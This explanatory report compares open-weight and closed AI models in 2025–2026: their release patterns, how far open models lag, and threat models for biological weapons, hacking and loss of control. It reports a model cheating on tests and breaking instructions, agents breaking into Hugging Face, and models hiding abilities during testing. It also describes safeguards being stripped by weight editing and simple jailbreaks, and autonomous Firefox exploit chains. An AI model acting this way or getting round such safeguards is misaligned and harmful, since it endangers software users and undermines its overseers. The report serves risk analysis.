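The table compares the main releases. It has no common score for ability because OpenAI compared gpt-oss with its own closed models, while Meta compared Muse Spark Open with Chinese models. The two coding scores are Meta's own results, reported in عرب 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). The last column lists each developer's known closed models that were stronger at the time. Dashes mark missing figures.

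| Date | Model | Total parameters | Licence | Reported ability | Stronger closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | – | MIT | – | None known |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Apache 2.0 | Near o3-mini | o3 and others |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | Near o4-mini | o3 and others |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Custom, with revenue limit | 85 on a coding test | None known |
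| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | 30 billion (unconfirmed) | Apache 2.0 | – | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | Custom, with security review | – | None known |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Custom, with revenue limit | 76.4 on the same coding test | Wonder, Wonder Full |

Muse Spark Open scored well below Kimi K3 on the coding test but above it on a test of how well a model chooses and uses tools, so there is no simple ranking of the two. Arab 48 also cautions that the results depend on how the tests were set up.

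Moonshot AI, Z.ai and DeepSeek best fit the pattern of escalation. Each kept publishing stronger models, apparently without keeping a better one for paying customers. The Llama models from 2023 to 2024 also fit this pattern.

Meta, which is known for open models, made the clearest reversal by releasing Muse Spark as a closed model, though it opened a later version of it six months afterwards. OpenAI's long gap after gpt-oss is better described as a pause than a reversal, because OpenAI has kept its existing open models available and continued to build small tools on them.

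Meta's releases in October fit a third pattern, in which a company opens a model once it has something better to sell. Meta announced Wonder on the Monday and released Muse Spark Open for free on the Thursday, so the free model was never competing with Meta's best paid one. It is unclear whether Meta planned this timing, since it had promised the weights for late summer and may have just missed that date. One release isn't enough to establish a policy, but the pattern will be much more convincing if Meta opens a Wonder model soon after launching its successor.

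OpenAI similarly began with open models somewhat weaker than o3, but the gap grew as its closed models improved. By November 2026, gpt-oss was several generations behind them.

Keeping open models a steady distance behind closed ones would still mean releasing stronger and stronger models. If a company always opens what was its best model six months earlier, its open models improve as fast as its closed ones. Any dangerous ability that appears in a closed model then becomes available to everyone six months later, unless the company makes an exception. The delay has some value because it gives people time to notice the danger and prepare for it, but it doesn't limit how capable the open models eventually become.

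### Why five companies can't settle the cause

Four of these five companies released a stronger open model after an earlier one, but that is not good evidence that one release leads to the next. Suppose that earlier releases had no effect and that each company independently had a 60% chance of publishing a stronger model, the figure used for strong competition in the example of the 200 imaginary companies. The chance that at least four of the five would do so is then about 34%.

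According to Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg presented Meta's return to open models as a way to challenge DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models were getting close to the American frontier. In the week that Meta released Muse Spark Open, Reflection AI announced its first model, Beam, and the French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4. Lambert points out that Meta's model was smarter than the other two and that its weights came out first. Since the three companies acted within days of each other, they were probably responding to the same rivals and to each other.

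The choice of companies also makes escalation look more common than it is. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are well known because they kept releasing strong open models. A company that published one modest model in 2025 and then gave up would be unlikely to appear in a timeline.

A comparison with companies that never released a small open model would help show whether such releases lead to larger ones, but there are few of these companies at the frontier. Anthropic faces much the same competition as OpenAI and has kept Claude closed throughout. That is consistent with small releases leading to larger ones, but equally consistent with Anthropic's view of the risks explaining why it has released neither.

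OpenAI is the most informative of the five because the pressure on it grew after its first release. By Lambert's count, more than twenty Chinese open models were better than the best Western ones before Meta and Reflection AI stepped in, so gpt-oss had fallen far behind. OpenAI had millions of downloads, a tested procedure for releasing weights and rivals that had overtaken it, yet it went fifteen months without publishing a stronger general model. The small release may have made a stronger one more likely, but it didn't guarantee one in that time.

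## What harm could a stronger open model do that earlier ones could not?

A stronger open model is more dangerous than a weaker one only if it gives somebody an ability they didn't have before. A threat model is an account of who could cause what harm with a model, and how. The most debated threat models concern biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control over AI systems. Hacking is by far the best documented, because researchers can safely let a model attack software on their own machines.

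### Biological weapons

The worry about biological weapons is mostly about amateurs. A state weapons programme already employs virologists, but someone with a science degree and a wish to kill thousands of people rarely has the laboratory experience to do it. A model raises the risk when it can make up for enough of that missing experience to let such a person succeed where they would otherwise fail. Anthropic has a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer promises stronger precautions) at about this point. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it said it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

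Amateur bioterrorists have mostly failed so far. Astral Codex Ten points out that the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism is zero, and the list leaves out some people the police caught before they released anything. But if those attackers failed for lack of skill, a model that supplies the skill would remove what has protected the public.

The most direct evidence on whether models supply it is a randomised trial published in February 2026, in which 153 novices did practical laboratory work. Access to language models from 2025 made no significant difference to the main outcome.

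That is good evidence against the idea that the models of 2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, but weaker evidence that they gave no help. Suppose a trial of this size had two equal groups, and 10% of people succeeded without a model and 20% with one. More often than not, the trial would fail to detect the difference. Such a doubling would matter a great deal for the risk of a rare catastrophe.

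Results on written tests had been more alarming. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, noted in 2025 that several leading models outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that OpenAI's o3, used skilfully, could already significantly help amateurs. Both results could be right, because a model may answer an expert's question well and still be little use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask or lacks the manual skill.

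Open models have since overtaken the ones in the trial. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. It also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison. Users can also modify a downloaded copy so that it doesn't refuse requests. The trial can't show whether a model like this helps a novice.

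### Greenblatt's case against campaigning

In 2025, Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. This is an average over all possible outcomes, including many years with no attack. He was comparing this with a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards.

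Most of the 100,000 deaths come from a small chance of a very large pandemic. COVID killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching his total would take an increase of about 0.3 points, or some pandemics worse than COVID. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many would-be attackers are even slightly competent, and because well-publicized early attacks could inspire more.

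He valued each life at between $1 million and $10 million, which makes the damage $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that publishing a model's weights, rather than selling access to it, could bring ordinary economic benefits that large.

Even so, he concluded that publishing such models would probably do more good than harm, because he was more worried about AI systems eventually taking control from humans. He put the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people. Open weights might reduce the danger of takeover by letting researchers outside the big companies study and retrain strong models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

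His conclusion depends heavily on these beliefs. A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so on his figures a year of open release saves lives overall if it reduces the later toll by more than one part in 16,000 (100,000 deaths out of 1.6 billion). Someone who expects a later toll a hundred times smaller would need a reduction of one part in 160. Nobody can measure an effect as small as one part in 16,000, and even its direction is uncertain. Greenblatt granted that open weights could also help outsiders speed up AI development, which he thought was probably bad.

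He wouldn't campaign for these releases, because the deaths are likely and the benefit is speculative. He thought a company would be acting unilaterally and aggressively if it published such a model without a decision from some impartial and legitimate body. But he advised people who fear AI takeover not to campaign against publication. On his view, they would be opposing something that probably helps them and making enemies of the many people who like open models.

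Some people want to oppose early, fairly harmless releases to set a precedent against later, more dangerous ones. Greenblatt found this unconvincing because it would mean a big political fight, for a doubtful gain, over a demand the campaigners don't fully believe in. He guessed that large companies and governments would lose interest in publishing weights once models became much more dangerous, though he admitted that a company might have commercial reasons to continue.

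That guess now looks a little less likely to be right. In August 2026, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights. Z.ai might have decided differently about a biological danger, because hacking is less deadly than a pandemic.

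Greenblatt did support less burdensome precautions. He wanted developers to leave virology out of the training data, test their models properly and push for companies that make DNA to screen their orders. He also thought people should hold AI companies to the safety promises they had already made. He said the case for open weights would be much weaker if these companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

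### Hacking

Criminals are the most likely to gain from an open model that can hack, because most of them lack skilled labour, while rich states can already hire experts. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, and an exploit is working code that takes advantage of it. Writing an exploit for a known vulnerability used to take a specialist days or weeks, and attacking a well-defended target requires several exploits that work together. A model becomes much more dangerous when it can build that whole chain of exploits with little human help.

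The non-profit SaferAI found that the open model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it, so it is hard to say how far behind Claude GLM-5.2 was.

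SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, so the organisation isn't neutral. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes strong technical skills, which the model showed better on bounded tasks than on multi-stage attacks or open-ended research into real targets.

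GLM-5.3 was better at complete attacks. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 29 September 2026) compared it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. One test, ExploitBench, uses flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Another, Anthropic's own, counts how often a model gains full control over what a program does next. The table shows Anthropic's results beside Z.ai's self-reported ones, which are taken from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

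| Measure | Reported by | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Full control of a program | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench score | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |

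The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be chance. But by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, at building attacks. So GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, a closed model from the spring, while the best closed models had moved further ahead.

Anthropic's researchers also worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one session the model found several in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. A cheaper version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

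Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The model as released refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But after the researchers edited the weights, refusals fell to 6%, or 14% for the Flash version, and the model could still do most of its normal work.

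Anthropic sells closed models, was preparing to list on the stock market and wants more regulation, so it gains if customers and governments distrust free Chinese models. A programmer's post on jyn.dev, *a year to fix security*, notes the financial motive but still treats the warning as credible. Z.ai also had a commercial reason to advertise how capable the model was. Better support comes from CAISI, which had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. CAISI is part of a government that competes with China, but it doesn't sell models.

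The cost of running GLM-5.3 limits who can use it. Tom's Hardware says an unrestricted copy would need enormous computing power to run at a useful speed. A teenager with a laptop couldn't run it that way, but an organised criminal group could rent the machines. Size alone doesn't explain GLM-5.3's skill, since the much larger Kimi K3 scored zero on Anthropic's program-control test.

### From a published fix to a working attack

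Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, ran the most realistic of these tests. Firefox is developed in public, so anyone can see a security fix in its code before the update reaches users. During that delay, called the patch gap, an attacker may be able to use the fix to find the flaw. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

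Researchers gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox and the public code changes made since, according to the Russian-language article *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). The model then worked alone for 12 to 48 hours, choosing which flaws to use and getting past the browser's layers of protection. The finished attack worked on every release between 17 September and 26 October, and could read a file from a victim's computer as soon as they opened a web page.

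All six successes relied partly on the same unpublished flaw, which the model rediscovered each time to escape from the isolated process in which Firefox handles web pages. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of work. That failure is consistent with Anthropic's results on ExploitBench, because the test covers only one component of Chrome and an attacker has to get through the rest as well.

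Epoch AI's result is easier to trust than Anthropic's or Z.ai's because Epoch AI has no model to sell. The ability to turn security fixes into exploits wasn't new. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes. But Anthropic could choose who used that model, which no one can do with GLM-5.3.

Mozilla has already adapted. Thomas explains in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that it plans to stagger some fixes so that an attacker who works out one flaw from the public code has fewer clues about the next one they need. This should make attacks slower and more expensive, but it won't help people who delay installing updates.

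### Losing control of a model anyone can copy

In the third threat model, the dangerous actor is the AI system itself, perhaps after somebody has retrained it. It would have to pursue aims its makers didn't intend and be able to keep going when people tried to stop it. An open model is already out of its developer's reach, so it wouldn't first have to escape from the developer's computers, as a closed model would.

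Today's open models don't seem capable enough to cause this kind of harm. Greenblatt thought open weights would probably do more harm than good once models could make AI research about 1.5 times faster, or could copy themselves, obtain computing power and adapt without human help. A model near that level might also hide its abilities during testing, so its developer might release it believing it was safe.

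Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that open models add only limited takeover risk because they trail closed ones by about six months. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people want, they can use that time to warn of the danger and prepare a response, and the defenders will still have the stronger AI afterward.

The argument depends on stronger systems existing first, and so far they have. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the models most capable at hacking have always been closed, with recent open ones 4 to 7 months behind. The argument also depends on those systems being aligned, and Alexander himself says that nobody currently knows how to align AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so defenders can't assume that a leading company's closed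 models are on their side.

Alexander argues that if closed systems aren't aligned, they'll become dangerous six months before open ones do, so banning open weights won't prevent the harm. That seems right if an unaligned system takes over as soon as it can. But a company might contain a closed model that it can't align by watching what it does, limiting its access to tools and switching it off when it misbehaves. Six months later, an open model with the same abilities would be the first that nobody was containing. In that case, open weights would add a serious risk, which the six-month lag would only delay.

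Even aligned systems would need people to act on their warnings in time. Firefox gives a rough idea of how much a few months can achieve. Its developers used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in a single release, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. GLM-5.3 appeared about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and enough flaws remained for it to break into six later releases in a $1,000 attack. A takeover attempt by a capable AI would presumably be harder to prepare for than a browser attack.

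Open models also show small signs of not always following instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular's tests of the model found both instruction violations and successful multi-stage attacks. Cheating on a test is much less serious than seeking power, but whoever runs such a model has to supervise it, and many people who download one won't.

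### What defenders and researchers gain

The same skills help people who protect software. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, among other open models, to investigate its break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt (both quoted by The Next Web).

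Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's argument that developers of free software and small security teams also need advanced tools, and that a few closed-model companies shouldn't control those tools. Price matters to such teams, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) says GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the leading American models. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as those models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities.

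Vulnerability counts are a crude way to compare the benefits of open and closed models, but by that measure the largest known gains for defenders came from models that outsiders couldn't download at the time. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Z.ai listed 2,436 across 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3, but it hadn't yet released the weights, so those finds didn't depend on open weights either.

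Open weights mainly help the defenders whom selective access leaves out. Hugging Face is a good example, and there are probably thousands of lesser-known ones whose work nobody has counted. Defenders also benefit more slowly than attackers, because they have to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix on every machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still out of date. Once installed, the fix protects that machine from that flaw permanently, so publishing a capable model could do more harm in the first months and more good later.

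The case for releasing strong open models looks weaker in biology. A software company can send out a fix within days, but nothing comparable protects people from a new virus. The main benefit Greenblatt cited was safety research, and researchers may not need the strongest models for that.

### Would small models be enough?

One reader of Greenblatt's argument objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's full-sized V3 and R1. They mostly worked with much smaller reasoning models, such as an 8-billion-parameter version distilled from R1 and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ. If so, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing good small models and holding back the large ones. Small models also suit Greenblatt's precaution of leaving biology out of the training data. A company that does this loses few customers, because people who need that knowledge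 will usually choose a large model anyway.

Others in the discussion replied that researchers did use Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama and would move to bigger models as the tools improved. Some safety questions may also arise only in very capable models. For instance, researchers can't use a small model to study how a system behaves once it is clever enough to hide its abilities.

Whether a small model is enough for defenders depends on the job. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small open model that checks text and images against written rules, and Mistral says it matches models seven times its size. Cisco has released open models that look for vulnerabilities in code. Investigating a live break-in is harder. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, and even GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A defender with only a laptop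 model would be badly outmatched by an attacker who rented enough hardware to run GLM-5.3.

Small open models can therefore provide much of the research benefit and some of the defensive benefit without the worst risks, as long as they are far from having dangerous abilities. This would no longer be true once a model that fits on a laptop could break into a browser the way GLM-5.3 did.

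## How far do the best open models trail closed ones?

In 2026 the best open models were mostly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Published estimates run from about two months to ten. They differ mainly because people used different tests, counted from different dates and disagreed about how close two scores must be to count as a match.

### How to compute a lag

An open model's lag on a test is the time between the date a closed model first scored at least as well and the open model's release.

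*How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), measures the lag with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores for science questions, programming and other tasks. Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 when it was released on 16 June 2026. OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.4 had reached that level on 5 March, 103 days (3.4 months) earlier.

The best closed model in June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, nine points more than GLM-5.2. No open model had reached 60 yet, so nobody could say how many months behind GLM-5.2 was. The 3.4-month lag measures how long open models took to match an earlier closed model's score, and it doesn't predict how long they will take to match Fable 5.

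Of the 324 open models in the comparison, 23 scored higher than every earlier open model, and yaroslavvb calculated how far each of these lagged behind closed models. The shortest lag was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the longest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3. The older figures are less reliable because the index uses today's hard tests, and models from 2023 score so low on them that their order is partly noise.

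Measuring the lag on release day also gives the shortest lag the open model will ever have. GLM-5.2's lag would have grown to 4.4 months by mid-July if no better open model had come out by then. Estimates that average over every day of the year therefore tend to be longer than those that use only release days.

### Epoch AI's estimates

Epoch AI first compared models on single tests. When OpenAI introduced o1, Epoch AI found that it beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. These gaps are hard to interpret because they don't show how long open developers will need to catch up.

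Epoch AI now uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. GPT-5 scores 150, and the original GPT-4 scores about 126. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which it rounded down to three in its headline. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval from 0 to 14.

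The gap has varied widely around those averages. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release. But in the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the comparison for the first five months of that year and found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11). This time, for each day in the period, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

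A model's ECI score depends partly on which benchmark results are available for it. To test whether differences between scores were significant, Epoch AI randomly resampled its full set of results many times and recalculated every score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has an ECI score of 140.8, slightly below the 141.6 of o3-mini, a closed model released six months earlier. OpenAI claimed that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, which scores 146.9. The gap makes that claim look too strong, but the interval around gpt-oss-120b's score runs from 135 to 148, so Epoch AI's data don't rule it out.

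### Why eight points is more than four months

A gap of eight ECI points should correspond to a lag of more than four months. OpenAI's o3-mini, which was close to the frontier in January 2025, scores 141.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159.4, a rise of nearly 18 points in fifteen months. At that rate, closed models take over six months to gain eight points.

Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, which favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

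For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level with 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so under the strict rule K2.6 was five months behind. But a two-point difference is well within the uncertainty, and GPT-5.2, released in December, was hardly any better than Gemini 3 Pro. If K2.6 counts as level with both, the first closed model clearly ahead of it was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February with a score of 155.3, and the lag shrinks to about two and a half months.

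Epoch AI calculates the gap in points by subtracting one score from the other each day. This doesn't require deciding which models have caught up with which, so uncertainty about that can't make the gap smaller.

Six months is probably the better estimate of the typical gap, because an open model that beats a closed one in only 5% of redraws is more likely to be worse than it than equal to it. The four-month figure is more useful to anyone preparing for dangerous open models, because it shows how soon an open model might have caught up.

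### Different skills, different lags

The lag also depends on the task. This table gives several estimates for GLM-5.2, all counted back from its release on 16 June 2026. Some of the lags in months are differences between release dates.

| Evaluator | What it tested | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
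| CAISI | Hacking, several tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI | A long attack on a simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, gave each model five attempts at every short task. The easiest tasks required only a technical background, and the hardest required more than ten years' experience in security. The simulated network had about 20 machines, and an attacker had to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

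AISI based its overall figure of 4 to 7 months on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the figure fits GLM-5.2 better. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), V4 Pro was between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on the short tasks, which would put it five to eight and a half months behind. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new.

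AISI warned readers not to apply its figures to other abilities, since it had tested only hacking. It also treated the network results as weaker evidence, because it has few such networks and a model can get stuck on one either because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI said it couldn't use the estimate to predict whether open models would repeat the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, about four months later, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit tests, which partly answered that question.

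Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for the same model. In October 2026 it reported that GLM-5.3 led the open models on its index of hacking ability and performed as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Some of the disagreement may come from the date the lag is counted back from. Counting back from the report gives March or April, around the time of Mythos Preview, while counting back from GLM-5.3's release gives January or February. An index that combines many tests can also easily give a different answer from two tests of exploit writing.

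The lag was about as long for a skill with no obvious connection to hacking. In September 2026 Epoch AI tested how well models reasoned about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and open models trailed closed ones by about seven months. The test used only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so the figure is rough.

CAISI has found that open models come closest to closed ones on exam questions and fall further behind on tasks that require many steps with tools. In December 2025 it published scores for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. Kimi beat Claude Opus 4 by five points on hard science questions, and it beat even GPT-5 on one set of school mathematics problems. But it solved 56% of a set of real programming problems, compared with 67% for Opus 4, and scored 16 points lower than Opus 4 on CVE-Bench, a hacking test. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in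 May, so by those two tests Kimi was more than five months behind.

Kimi K3's results were even more uneven. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), when Moonshot AI launched the model in July 2026, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, including web page design, on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Those rankings alone could suggest that the lag had almost disappeared.

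A week later, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their own tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did not run code of its own choosing through any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the leading American models did so through 20 on average. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

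The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot AI may have trained K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters block such requests. This is speculation based partly on an American official's accusation. Whatever the reason, a general score was a poor guide to how dangerous K3 would be at hacking.

### Public and private tests

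Many people suspect that these figures understate how far open models are behind. Questions from a public benchmark may end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train its model on very similar tasks. Both raise the score more than the model's real ability. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low partly for this reason, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

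A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks measured the time between a closed model first reaching a score of 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and an open model reaching the same score. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. The gap widened on both kinds of benchmark from early 2025.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares models on WeirdML, a private test in which they write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. It reports that no open model had matched OpenAI's o1-preview eleven months after its release in September 2024. The post calls its conclusions tentative because there were so few models to compare.

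On popular public tests, an open model caught up with o1-preview much sooner. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used tests such as a mathematics competition and a large set of expert questions, and found that DeepSeek's updated R1 had caught up by May 2025, after 8.5 months. The disagreement with WeirdML is what one would expect if DeepSeek had trained for the public tests, but it doesn't prove that, because WeirdML's programming problems are also different from exam questions.

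The usual reply is that private tests exaggerate the gap because of how people run them. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they use an outside host that promises not to keep the data. Hosts sometimes set a model up badly, which makes it perform slightly worse. Such faults are hard to notice, and they affect only open models, because a closed model runs on its developer's service or that of a licensed partner.

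CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) helps settle this, at least for one model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. To check its setup, it reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published for two public tests. It then gave the model PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. Here are the scores in percent, next to those on SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test:

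| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 points behind on the private one. Bad hosting can't explain the much larger gap on the private test. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

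But SWE-bench Verified is an easier test, and differences look smaller when most models score near the top. Comparing the odds of passing (three to one for a model that passes 75% of the time) partly corrects for this. GPT-5.5's odds were 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one, so its lead was still much larger on the private test. Opus 4.8's odds, however, were about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, so some of the difference between the tests probably reflects what each model happens to be good at.

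Private tests have other problems that would make closed models seem to reach a given level sooner than they did. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and testing a closed model on the ARC-AGI puzzles requires sending them to its developer. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky early score.

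Public tests probably understate the gap, as the findings from Epoch AI, CAISI and the comparison of 17 benchmarks all suggest. The comparison's estimate of the shortfall is around four months, but that could easily be too high, given the faults in private testing. Adding one to three months to a public-test estimate seems reasonable, though nobody has measured the effect well enough to be confident.

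### Is the gap closing?

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the gap is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed model introduced a new kind of ability, and measure how long open models took to catch up. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B didn't pass GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview. Kimi K2.6 took only 4.8 months to catch up with Claude Opus 4.5, which they regard as the start of the era of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

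Three eras are too few to establish a rule like that, and the result depends on which closed model starts each era. On their own tests, GPT-5.2 was better than Opus 4.5, and open models took six months to pass it. With GPT-5.2 as the target, the time open models needed to catch up fell by only 30% from the previous era.

Closed models also came out more often. The leading companies released a new one every 120 days on average in the second era and every 51 days in the third, according to Cloutier and colleagues. So although the lag of open models fell from 8.5 months to 4.8 between those eras, it grew from about two closed releases to about three.

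The starting point of a trend matters just as much. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was nearly ten months behind on the Artificial Analysis index. The best open models since then have mostly trailed by two to three and a half months, so the gap appears to have shrunk a lot. But R1, which came out a month after V3, reached several of o1-preview's scores just over four months after o1-preview's release. A trend measured from R1 is more likely to show that the gap has grown.

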